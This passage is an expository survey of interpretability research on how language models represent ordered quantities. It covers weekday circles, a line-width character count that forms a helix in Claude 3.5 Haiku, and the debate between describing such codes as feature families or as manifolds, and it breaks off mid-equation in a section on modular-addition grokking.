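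The dictionary for layer 7 of GPT-2 small has roughly 25,000 atoms, which the team divided into 1,000 clusters. They rebuilt the activation vectors from one cluster's atoms at a time and plotted them along their principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the points vary most. They inspected about 500 clusters by eye. One had the days of the week in order around a circle, another had the months, and a third had the years of the twentieth century. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was active, so the full figure is closer to a cone.

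The roughly 2,700 clusters in Mistral 7B, a larger model, again included circles for weekdays and months. The word "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

The team also ranked GPT-2's 1,000 clusters by S × (1 − M), which placed weekdays 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Combining the two scores differently kept weekdays and years near the top but moved months down to 105th. In Mistral, the team found no other features that were obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. They could not tell whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions or are missed by the method.

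### Moving a day around the circle

A circle in a plot may play no part in a model's behaviour, so Engels and colleagues tested whether the models use these circles. They gave the models every prompt of the form "Two days from Monday is", with durations of one to seven days, and the equivalent prompts for months.

| Model | Weekday problems correct | Month problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
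| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 did about as well as random guessing, although it has the circles. Having a circle is therefore not enough for doing the arithmetic.

In the other two models, the team intervened on the activation vector at the word for the starting day or month. They fitted a linear map from the vector's first five principal components to a position on a circle, which for day number α is (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). They then changed this position to that of a different day and set everything else in the vector to its average over all prompts, so the model could get the day only from the circle.

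In the early layers, this intervention changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one for the new day, across both models and both tasks. It usually worked better than replacing all five components, which left the rest of the vector in place, including any other trace of the old day. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the end of the prompt.

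The circle from the SAE clusters also worked. The team measured success by the model's score for the old answer minus its score for the new one, so a negative result means the new answer scored higher. At layer 8 of Mistral, the plane from the clusters gave −2.01 on the weekday problems, and a circle fitted to those prompts gave −2.58. When the team used the same two planes at layer 6, the one from the clusters gave −2.32 and the fitted one gave 0.03. The unsupervised method thus seems to have found a plane that several layers share, while the fitted circle was partly specific to its own layer.

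The team also moved the point off the circle, to 100 angles and to distances between zero and twice the radius. Mistral's answers suggested that the angle determines which day the model uses. These results are good evidence that the plane carries the starting day into the calculation. They don't show how the model then adds the duration. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traces that step in Llama 3.1 8B to a base-10 mechanism that the model also uses for ordinary numbers.

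The seven weekdays mostly sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between, so they don't show whether the circle is continuous. To test this, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Tuesday". In layer 30, the late version of each day lay towards the next day and the early version towards the previous one, as we would expect if the model represented time continuously.

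*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes this reading. It measures how sensitive the representation is to perturbation and which parts of the ring the activations occupy. It concludes that there is little evidence of meaningful states between the days, and that the weekdays are better described as seven discrete spokes. If so, seven labels and a circular order describe them completely. The intervention results would still hold, because they require only seven positions in a shared plane. But weekdays would be a poor example of a continuous code, and the case for manifolds would have to rest on quantities with many more values, such as dates and years.

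### Linear without being one-dimensional

An early version of the work by Engels and colleagues started a discussion about what the linear representation hypothesis claims. In a 2024 note for Anthropic, Olah separates two ideas that earlier statements of the hypothesis had combined. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that the vector for several features together is the sum of their separate vectors, and that a more intense feature has a longer vector in the same direction.

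Olah considers mathematical linearity much more fundamental than the idea that each feature has only one dimension. Most interpretability methods can adapt with little change if some features have several dimensions. But if features didn't combine by addition or vary in intensity by scaling, researchers would have to reconsider basic questions, such as how to interpret a network's weights.

Each position on a circular feature can define a ray from the origin. Moving out along the ray makes the same value more intense, and turning to another ray changes the value. The cones that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 fit this description. A linear probe for Tuesday can still work, because Tuesday has its own ray. Olah compares such a feature to an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of which is privileged. A list of labelled features has to pick out some of these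 rays, but nothing about the manifold makes one selection better than another. Engels and colleagues accept the distinction between being linear and being one-dimensional. Their circles lie in a small linear subspace and are non-linear only in the sense that this subspace is not a line.

Bhalla and colleagues write the general model as

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over a small set of active manifolds.

Here x is the activation vector, mᵢ is a point on manifold i, and fᵢ places that point in activation space. For a sentence about buying a red car on a Tuesday, x might be a point on the weekday circle plus a point on a loop of colours, plus contributions from whatever else is active. If manifold i is a ray, every point on it is a multiple of one fixed direction, so fᵢ(mᵢ) = αᵢvᵢ with αᵢ ≥ 0. If all the manifolds are rays, the sum becomes

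x = Σ αᵢvᵢ,

which is the linear representation hypothesis in its one-dimensional form. A believer in manifolds can therefore accept every well-established single feature as a special case. Bhalla and colleagues use the model as a setting that they can analyse exactly, and do not assert that networks obey it.

Engels and colleagues proved that superposition remains possible for multidimensional features, because the number of nearly perpendicular k-dimensional subspaces that fit into d dimensions grows exponentially with d. But the exponent in their lower bound is proportional to d/k², so going from lines (k = 1) to planes (k = 2) divides it by four. The true number may be larger, since their upper bound is far higher. If it is close to the lower bound, training should strongly favour fitting each feature into as few dimensions as possible.

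### Distance along the curve

If a curve is one feature, the distance between two points on it should correspond to a difference in meaning. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, worked out when distance along a manifold matches distance in meaning. They define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between each pair. A feature that is only present or absent has a single value. The date, for example, has 365 values on a loop, so 31 December is one day from 1 January.

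They make two assumptions about the representation, with every vector scaled to length 1. The first is that the feature's values correspond continuously and one-to-one with the directions that represent them. The representation therefore has the same topology as the feature, so a range of values becomes a curve, a cycle becomes a loop, and separate values become separate points.

The second assumption concerns cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For nearby values a distance d apart, the similarity is g(d²), where g is a smooth function that starts at 1 and slopes downwards. Any two vectors u and v of length 1 satisfy ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v). When d is small, g(d²) is approximately 1 + g′(0)d², so

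‖u − v‖ ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d.

A path along the manifold is made of many such small steps, so its length is proportional to the length of the corresponding path through the feature's values.

The second assumption only has to hold for neighbouring values. The straight-line distance between values that are far apart can be uninformative. In the narrowly tuned eight-unit code, it levels off, while the distance along the loop keeps growing in proportion to the angle.

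Modell and colleagues checked these predictions on the years in GPT-2, using the representations that Engels and colleagues had extracted. Position along the curve matched the order of the years with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years lay farther apart than earlier ones. They then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances on this scale.

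In a text-embedding model from OpenAI, which turns a whole text into one vector, dates fitted an ordinary yearly cycle, with a correlation of 0.97. In the same model, colours lay around a loop in the order of the colour wheel, but the distances between them matched those on the wheel only weakly.

The correlation for the logarithmic scale is weaker evidence than it appears, because Modell and colleagues adopted that scale after the plain one had failed. The embeddings matched a simple cycle only after they were reduced to a few principal components, and the omitted components often had clear structure too. Similarity in the models therefore probably reflects more than distance on a calendar. Flat plots can also hide part of a shape. In Mistral 7B, the circles for weekdays and months rise and fall along a third dimension, which the plots by Engels and colleagues do not show.

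The shape affects computation as well as similarity, because it limits what a later layer can compute with a weighted sum. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*. A feature field is a feature whose value is a function, such as a belief that assigns a probability to every possible day. A linear field probe has a direction for every point in the function's domain (here, every day), whereas an ordinary linear probe has only one direction. The field probe's directions form a curve or surface, and their readings together give the function.

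Yocum and colleagues prove that the geometry of this curve or surface fully determines which functions the network can represent linearly. If the probe directions for the days form a flat circle, every such function is a constant plus a single cosine wave. The network could then represent the belief that the day is probably around Tuesday, but not the belief that it is either Tuesday or Friday, which has two peaks. Representing two peaks would require the loop to bend into more dimensions. Yocum and colleagues also report evidence that feature fields emerge in transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

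### Choosing a shape to fit

Modell and colleagues had to propose a shape for each feature before they could test it. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a way to compare several proposals. The user labels every input with its value y, for example the date as a fraction of the year. Each candidate shape then prescribes a distance dᵢⱼ between any two labels. The method looks for a linear map W from activation vectors to a space of a few dimensions, usually three, in which the distances between points match the prescribed ones as closely as possible. It scores the match on inputs that it did not use for fitting:

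stress = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ².

The shape with the lowest stress wins. The following table gives the distance from 1 January that four of the seven candidates prescribe.

| Shape | A quarter of a year later | Half a year later | 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Semicircle | 0.77 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Circle | 1.41 | 2 | 0 |
| Separate clusters | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The circle is easy to distinguish from the line at the end of the year. The line and the semicircle are much harder to tell apart because their distances grow in similar proportions.

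Tiblias and colleagues gave language models with 2 to 70 billion parameters short descriptions of three people, followed by a question about time. When the question was who did something first, the representations of the dates formed a circle in almost every model. Durations and frequencies fitted a logarithmically spaced line, but this may be because the labels in the data were also spaced logarithmically. When the same descriptions were followed by a question about who was born in a particular season, the representations of the dates at the end of the prompt formed separate clusters. So even a single model does not always represent a quantity on the same manifold.

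Like Engels and colleagues, they intervened on the model. Adding random noise to the subspace the method had found lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy, even when that subspace had only two dimensions. The same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the model's accuracy depends on the subspace, but it doesn't show that the particular shape matters, because noise damages a row of clusters as readily as a circle.

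Stress scores for different shapes were often so close that Tiblias and colleagues had to repeat the comparison on 500 resampled versions of the results to rank them. They raise the possibility that models maintain several valid shapes at once and use different ones depending on context.

The method can choose only among shapes that someone has already thought of, and the labels can make a fit show structure that the network lacks. Suppose a network gave each weekday its own perpendicular direction, so that all the days were equally far apart. A linear map could still send those seven directions to evenly spaced points on a circle in weekday order, because the labels supply the order. New sentences about the same seven days would seem to confirm the fit, but leaving some days out of the fitting would expose the mistake, as would a method that uses no labels. Engels and colleagues found their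 clusters without labels, which makes the clusters stronger evidence for the weekday circle than a fitted probe. Tiblias and colleagues found that randomised labels fitted badly on their own data, so their map could not produce every possible arrangement.

Dates and colours have an obvious shape to try, but Modell and colleagues concede that many features do not. They give emotions as an example where a reasonable starting guess is hard to find. They also say that proposing and checking shapes by hand cannot scale to a whole network.

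A later method removes part of the guesswork. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) starts from the ordinary linear probe, which predicts a fixed target, such as the year z, from the activation vector x. The new probe learns the target as well. It minimises

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w · xᵢ − b)²

plus penalties for large weights and for functions f that bend too much. Here f may be any smooth function of the year with a fixed average and spread, which prevents the trivial solution f = 0. The probe then looks for further functions, each uncorrelated with those before it, and uses regression to find the direction uₖ that goes with each fₖ. Together they give the curve

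φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … .

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B with the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The model represented some of the learned functions more precisely than the year itself. Once rotated so that each was as concentrated as possible, the functions roughly separated the decades, as a set of decade detectors would. For 17,381 places in the United States, many of the rotated functions picked out individual states. Adding vectors that follow the time curve to the model's activations also influenced the release years it gave for famous works. A researcher using this probe does not have to guess how the curve bends, but must still choose the quantity, supply its value for every input and decide whether those values lie on a line, a loop or a plane.

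## The case that both descriptions fit the same code

A language model that writes text in lines of fixed width must track how many characters the current line already contains. This count is a good test case for the dispute over lists and curves because it takes many values and a researcher knows the true value at every point in a text. Gurnee and colleagues studied the count in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found both a family of ten features and a curve. They concluded that the two describe the same object, and they traced how the model uses that object in its calculation.

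### When to break a line

Much of the text that language models learn from, such as source code, emails and court rulings, has lines of a fixed maximum width. At the end of a line, the model should predict a newline character instead of the next word. A person can see how much room is left, but a model receives only tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented by numbers, and a token's number doesn't indicate how many characters it has. The model also has to infer the line width from earlier lines, because it isn't given in the text.

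One prompt in the study has lines of at most 50 characters and stops after "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum". It needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so it does not fit and Haiku predicts a newline. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word should be "tin", which fits, and Haiku writes it. To get both cases right, the model needs the number of characters so far, the line width, the difference between them and the length of the word it is about to write.

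For the main experiments, the team took varied prose, removed every newline and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it assigned a high probability to newlines in the right places.

### Four readings of the character count

The team began with features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers together. Of its 10 million features, ten had smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the character count. At most counts, two of these features are active. On the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, for example, one was a feature for counts of about 35 to 55 and the other for about 45 to 65. Features for higher counts have wider ranges. Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten features to curve detectors and to place cells.

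They also averaged the activation vectors from an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95 per cent of the variance in these 150 averages. On this reading, the model's estimate of the count is the position of the activation vector in a six-dimensional subspace.

The averages lie along a single twisting curve in that subspace, which looks like a helix in the first three components. The point on the curve nearest to the vector's projection into the subspace gives the count, and the length of the projection gives the model's confidence in that count.

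Finally, the team trained 150 probes, one for each count, which together assign a probability to each count. Their typical error was 5 characters, so the model's estimate in these early layers is somewhat imprecise, as the broad tuning curves also suggest.

The best evidence that the list of features and the curve describe the same code is that the curve can be rebuilt from the features. The team reconstructed the activation vectors from the ten features alone and averaged them for each count. The resulting curve closely followed the original, with slight kinks near the feature directions. Ten features were enough for 150 values because the two or three active at a time interpolate between their own positions.

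An ordinary linear probe could have hidden all of this. Fitted after layer 1, it predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 means perfect prediction. That might seem to show that the model stores the count along one direction, but a linear probe tests only whether there is some direction along which activations rise steadily with the count. Suppose the model placed count n at the point

(cos(2πn/150), sin(2πn/150), n/150).

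This is one turn of a helix. A probe that reads only the third coordinate would predict the count with an R² of 1, although that coordinate has only about 8 per cent of the variance. We would learn nothing about the other 92 per cent from the probe's success. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 150, even an R² of 0.985 still leaves a typical error of about 5 characters, and a single character can decide whether a word fits.

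### Why the curve ripples

A single direction represents 150 values poorly. For a model to distinguish 41 from 42, the spacing between neighbours has to exceed the noise, and with equal spacing the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. Transformers rescale activation vectors from layer to layer, which makes large differences in length hard to use. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would solve this problem but require 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions is a compromise, because all its points can be about equally far from the origin while neighbours are still far enough apart to distinguish.

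Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the effect of limited space with a toy model. They arrange 150 vectors of length 1 around a circle, so that each is similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. They then look for the five-dimensional arrangement that best preserves these similarities. On a circle, the solution keeps a constant and the first two harmonics. If each vector originally resembled only its very close neighbours, the similarity of two points an angle δ apart becomes approximately

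S(δ) = (1 + 2 cos δ + 2 cos 2δ) / 5.

Keeping one harmonic gives three dimensions instead of five, and keeping three gives seven. The following table shows the similarities in each case.

| Dimensions | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.13 | −0.21 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.37 | −0.23 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.14 |

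In five dimensions, the similarity drops below zero and becomes positive again on the far side of the circle. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, the engineering term for oscillation around a sharp peak in a signal. Adding dimensions narrows the central peak, which makes neighbouring values easier to tell apart, but it also adds ripples. The curve itself looks wavy when drawn in three dimensions.

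Haiku's count vectors have the same pattern. Vectors for nearby counts are similar, and as the counts get farther apart, the similarity becomes negative and then positive again. This pattern appears in the average vectors, the probes and the directions of the ten features. From layer to layer, the peak became narrower and the ringing stronger, as the toy model would predict for a more precise estimate. In terms of single features, ringing is the interference that comes with superposition.

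The team also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same kind of ringing. In three dimensions they formed a loop like the seam of a baseball, which resembles the shapes that Modell and colleagues plotted for colours, dates and years.

These models show that we should expect ripples when many ordered values share a small space. The rippled curve that Gurnee and colleagues call optimal is optimal for a pattern of similarities they chose in advance. Besides limited space, regularities in text are another candidate explanation, since Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive similar curves from them in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*.

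### How the model counts

Haiku does most of its counting in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. A head computes a vector called a query for the current token and a vector called a key for each earlier token. The larger the dot product of query and key, the more attention the earlier token receives. The head's output is a sum of transformed copies of the earlier tokens' vectors, weighted by attention. Gurnee and colleagues estimated that attention heads affect the representation of the count four times as much as the network's other main components, so they analysed only the heads.

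In principle, one head could count alone. Suppose it gives an attention weight of α to every token since the last newline and the rest of its attention to the newline itself. If the newline contributes nothing and each token contributes its length ℓ along a fixed direction u, the output after j tokens is

α(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓⱼ) u,

which is proportional to the character count. But attention weights add up to 1, so the head runs out of attention after 1/α tokens. Its output also lies along a single direction, with the poor resolution that this entails.

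Several heads in Haiku specialise in different stretches of the line. One head in the first layer attends to the newline for about the first four tokens. During this stretch, its output favours character counts of 5 to 20 and suppresses counts of 30 to 80, which is reasonable because three tokens usually come to about 15 characters. Later in the line, the head spreads its attention over the preceding tokens, and its output favours a count of about 40, adjusted down if those tokens are short and up if they are long.

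Each such head's output lies along an almost straight line. The outputs change at different points in the text and in different directions, so their sum is curved. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding six heads from the second layer, which refine the first layer's estimate, raises the R² to 0.97.

### How it compares the count with the width

On newline tokens, Haiku represents the width of the line that just ended, using a curve much like the one for the current count. Some attention heads compare the two, taking the query from the count and the key from the width. Gurnee and colleagues call them boundary heads.

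A single circle is enough to show how such a comparison can work. Let each character correspond to an angle ω, so that a line width of k lies at the angle ωk. The head takes the current count i and rotates it forward by ε characters, to the angle ω(i + ε). The dot product of query and key is then

cos(ω(i + ε − k)),

which is largest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the width of the line. If both quantities lay along a single direction, the dot product would be proportional to i × k. For a count of 45 it would be 2,250 with a width of 50 and 6,750 with a width of 150, so the head would respond more strongly to the line with more room left.

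This rotation fails for most bent curves, because no linear map moves every point along to the next one. It works for a curve built from harmonics, because a shift along the curve rotates each harmonic within its own plane. Haiku's curve is close to this form. Harmonics explain at most 10 per cent less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which explain as much as any set of that many directions can.

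The measurements in Haiku fit this account. Before the head's transformation, the probe directions for count and width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. After the transformation, the best match for each count is a slightly larger width, with a cosine similarity close to 1. A random head in the same layer produces almost no alignment.

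A single boundary head cannot measure the remaining space precisely. For example, one head produces similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain. Haiku therefore uses sets of about three heads with different offsets. In the set that the team examined most closely, one head's output varies most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, a second's when 10 to 20 remain, and a third's when 5 to 15 remain. Each output is again almost a straight line, but their sum is a curve on which all the values are evenly spaced. Two principal components capture 92 per cent of the variance in this representation.

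Near the end of the network, Haiku has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. It represents the two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where one is larger from those where the other is. A diagonal line does the same on a graph with one quantity on each axis. When applied to real text, a boundary found from average vectors separated tokens before a newline from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91. This means that 91 per cent of the time, a randomly chosen token that precedes a newline scores higher than a randomly chosen token that does not. Some of the errors come from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word.

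### Removing, replacing and fooling the count

To test whether Haiku relies on the six-dimensional subspace, the team set the activations within that subspace to zero in one early layer. This greatly worsened Haiku's predictions where the next token was a newline but had little effect elsewhere.

They also replaced one count with another. At the end of the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for a different count c:

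new activation = old activation − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

Changing the count in this way changed whether Haiku broke the line, even when the change was limited to the six dimensions. A similar intervention worked in the two-dimensional subspace that represents how much room is left on the line.

In another test, Gurnee and colleagues used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters @@, which mark the start of a changed passage in files that compare versions of code, where it makes sense to restart the count after the marker. When the team put @@ into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads divided their attention between the newline and the marker, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break properly. The team calls this a "visual illusion".

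They then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Most pairs only moderately reduced the probability of a newline, which was originally 0.79, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. The few pairs that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols such as >> and }}. Pairs that drew more attention away from the earlier newline also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

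These are strong tests of the mechanism, but they do not distinguish between the list and the curve. The average vector for a count is a point on the curve and is also closely approximated by a mixture of two or three features, so replacing it changes both the position on the curve and the mixture. Deleting the subspace also affects both descriptions, because the subspace contains the whole curve and most of what the ten features represent.

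### What each description contributed

Gurnee and colleagues regard features and manifolds as dual descriptions. The activity of the ten features describes the count completely, apart from the reconstruction error, and so does a position on the curve. The calculation can also be described both ways, with a boundary head as either a table of weights between count features and width features or, geometrically, a rotation.

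The features were essential for finding the mechanism. The team first tried using only probes and interventions and made little progress. They started with one-dimensional linear probes and did not know to separate line width from character count, or that Haiku represents the width only on newline tokens. A graph of the interactions between features on one prompt pointed them toward the mechanism. In a boundary head, the strongest interaction was between a feature for a current count of 35 to 50 characters and one for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters.

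Even so, the features were hard to understand individually. The team found dozens that seemed related to newlines, but looking through examples, the usual method, did not reveal how they differed. Their roles became clear only when the team measured them on text with known counts and widths.

The geometry made the explanation much shorter. With ten features for each quantity, the table for one boundary head would have 100 entries, but a rotation and an offset can replace it. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of understanding many separate pieces a "complexity tax". The geometry also helped the team predict that there were more boundary heads. After finding one, they reasoned that a single head could not produce a curved output, and they then found the others.

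Ordering a family of features can also reduce this burden, as the shared weight pattern of InceptionV1's curve detectors shows. The burden is therefore greatest when the features are listed in no order, and ordering them removes much of the disagreement between the two descriptions.

The study also weakens the objection that any choice of features along a curve is arbitrary. Dictionaries of different sizes divided Haiku's count into very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the start of the line gives the features a fixed point to develop from. A circle has no such point, so the finding may not carry over to angles or weekdays.

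The equivalence is incomplete in one respect. Three features respond to roughly the same range, 20 to 45 characters, but one does so at every line width, another responds more strongly on wide lines, and the third responds more strongly to counts close to the end of the line. A curve of averages for each count cannot show this difference, because each average combines all the widths. A geometric description that included it would need a surface, with count and line width as its coordinates.

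The geometric description also applies in fewer cases. The team could draw the curve because they knew the count at every token, and they concede that the approach takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult when nobody knows how to measure the quantity. They relied on features alone for the part of the calculation that chooses the next word.

### Line breaking in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for the same curve in open-weight models. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested several families of models. The table gives their results for five of them.

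| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best R² of a linear probe | Variance in the first three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 94% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 95% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 95% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 79% |

Most of the models had a smooth, ordered curve that was simpler than Haiku's, with three components holding nearly all the variance of the averages. The layers where the count was easiest to read came later than in Haiku. GPT-2 had a less regular curve and did poorly on the task at every size, although its largest version has several times as many parameters as Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky think that exposure to formatted text during training matters more than size. Probes did about equally well on the two Pythia models, but the larger model predicted far more of the newlines,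 so a readable count is not enough for accurate line breaking.

As in the original study, SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B had hill-shaped tuning curves whose peaks covered nearly the whole line. When Sinii and Balagansky projected the average vectors onto the subspace spanned by the selected features, the curve hardly changed. This is a weaker test than the one in Haiku, because a subspace can contain a curve even if the features' own activations would not reconstruct it.

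Using a single width also leaves some doubt about what the curve represents. When every line has 150 characters, the number of characters so far, the fraction of the line written and the number of characters remaining all determine one another. In the three strongest models with a measured rotation, the helix made about one turn per 155 characters, close to the length of the line. Only tests on text with several widths could show whether the helix tracks the count or the position relative to the end of the line.

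Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested Llama 3.1 8B at widths of up to 300 characters. They found a similar helix in layer 5, where three components accounted for 97 per cent of the variance of the averages. Removing those three dimensions sharply increased the model's errors at every width tested, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect.

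Todd and colleagues then trained a small set of additional weights to bring the activations closer to an ideal helix, without giving the model the correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the correct line breaks reduced it to 4.6. A description of the curve can therefore serve as a training target. But most of the improvement must have come from changes other than the cleaner curve, because copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error just to 12.9.

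In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer from scratch to break lines at one fixed width. The curve for the character count formed fairly abruptly, just as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the count's subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve took shape.

### The same comparison in other tasks

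Llama 3.1 70B uses a similar mechanism to end a sentence after a set number of words. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave the model requests such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". Three attention heads in one layer tracked how much of the sentence remained. One was most active fairly early, one in the middle and one right at the end, and their ranges overlapped like those of Haiku's boundary heads.

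The same heads worked when the prompt did not state a length. After two random strings of equal length, the model usually ended a third at the same length. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from shorter strings, and the model then ended the third string at about the shorter length. In these heads, the target length and the current position lay on two curves, which matched best where the two numbers were equal. Dunefsky and colleagues also found the heads at work in tables drawn with text characters and in tweets quoted in news articles. Gurnee and Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study, so the replication is not fully independent, but it used a different model and task.

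This kind of sharing does not seem to extend to every ordered quantity. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B had ordered representations of digits, months and size adjectives, each in a separate subspace, with no common direction for order.

### Where no clean curve appeared

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for Haiku's pattern in four other tasks, using Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. The quantities were the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column in a table, and the order of magnitude of numbers in ordinary text. For each quantity, they averaged the activation vectors at each value and counted the principal components needed to explain 90 per cent of the variance. In the Gemma models, they also examined the 20 SAE features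 that varied most with the quantity. They called a feature selective if its peak activation was more than three times its average, and monotonic if its activation only rose or only fell as the value increased.

| Quantity | Components for 90% of variance | Selective features of 20 (2B, 9B) | Monotonic features of 20 (2B, 9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 15, 9 | 4, 5 |
| Table column | 1 | – | – |
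| Indentation | 2–3 | 7, 8 | 4, 4 |
| Table row | 1–4 | 8, 10 | 2, 1 |
| Order of magnitude | 4–5 | 12, 10 | 0, 0 |

Bassi and Tomar regard brackets and table columns as replications of the curve in Haiku, but the evidence for this is weak. If one component accounts for over 90 per cent of the variance, the averages lie close to a straight line, whereas Haiku's curve needs six components to reach 95 per cent. For bracket depth in Gemma-2-2B, the vectors for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and only the vector for depth 0 was distinct. One component can then explain most of the variance just by separating "no brackets" from "some brackets". Probes for bracket depth were near-perfect on the examples used to fit them but right on only 53 to 57 per cent of new ones.

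Order of magnitude did not form a clean curve in any of the three models. The averages showed no clear progression from small numbers to large ones, and the tuning curves of the SAE features were erratic. A linear probe still predicted the magnitude on new text, with an R² of 0.54 to 0.69 in its best layer. As with Haiku's count, the probe's success did not reveal the shape of the representation.

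Bassi and Tomar also measured how much each attention head rearranged the distances between the average vectors. Some heads in Qwen3-4B rearranged them strongly for both indentation and magnitude. The values stayed largely in order for indentation, as they do in Haiku's boundary heads, but not for magnitude. No SAEs were available for Qwen3-4B, so the study could not show a feature family and this kind of rotation in the same model.

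Replacing the three main directions for a quantity with those from a token with a different value greatly reduced the probes' accuracy, while replacing random directions usually had almost no effect. This shows that the information is concentrated in those three directions, but Bassi and Tomar did not test whether the change affected what the models wrote, so the result doesn't establish that the models use it.

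They suggest that clean curves appear when a model can compute the quantity from the current token alone, and that quantities which depend on other tokens or on meaning have more complicated representations. Haiku's character count is a counterexample, since it depends on every token in the line and still has a very clean curve. The examples also fit the rule poorly, because a column separator looks the same in every column. Practice may explain the clean curves better. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the clarity of their results to the task being common in training data and to Haiku performing it well.

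The negative result for magnitude also calls for some caution. The numbers came from varied text, and the probes often fitted the training examples much better than new ones. Wu and colleagues found neurons tuned to number in Gemma models, but they used a single fixed sentence. A curve for magnitude might be easier to find under similarly controlled conditions.

The two descriptions tended to fail together, as we would expect if a feature family and a curve describe the same representation. Where the order of magnitude had no orderly curve, it also had no orderly family of features. In GPT-2, the curve for the character count was irregular, and the features were less cleanly tuned than in the stronger models. So switching from features to geometry may not help with a quantity that the features describe badly.

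## Whether networks calculate with the whole curve

GPT-2's circle of weekdays shows that a network can have an orderly curve without being able to do arithmetic with it. Later layers might also read only one of a curve's coordinates, in which case a single feature would describe everything the network uses. Arithmetic is a good test because researchers can predict what a calculation on the curve should give and where it should fail. The earliest detailed evidence comes from small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero at a fixed point, like the hours on a clock.

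### Adding angles on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the possible pairs, which it quickly memorised. Much later in training, it began to answer the other pairs correctly, and the team worked out from its weights how it did this.

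The network represents a number n by the point (cos wn, sin wn) on a circle. Here w is k × 360/113 degrees, and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. It then combines the points for a and b using two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

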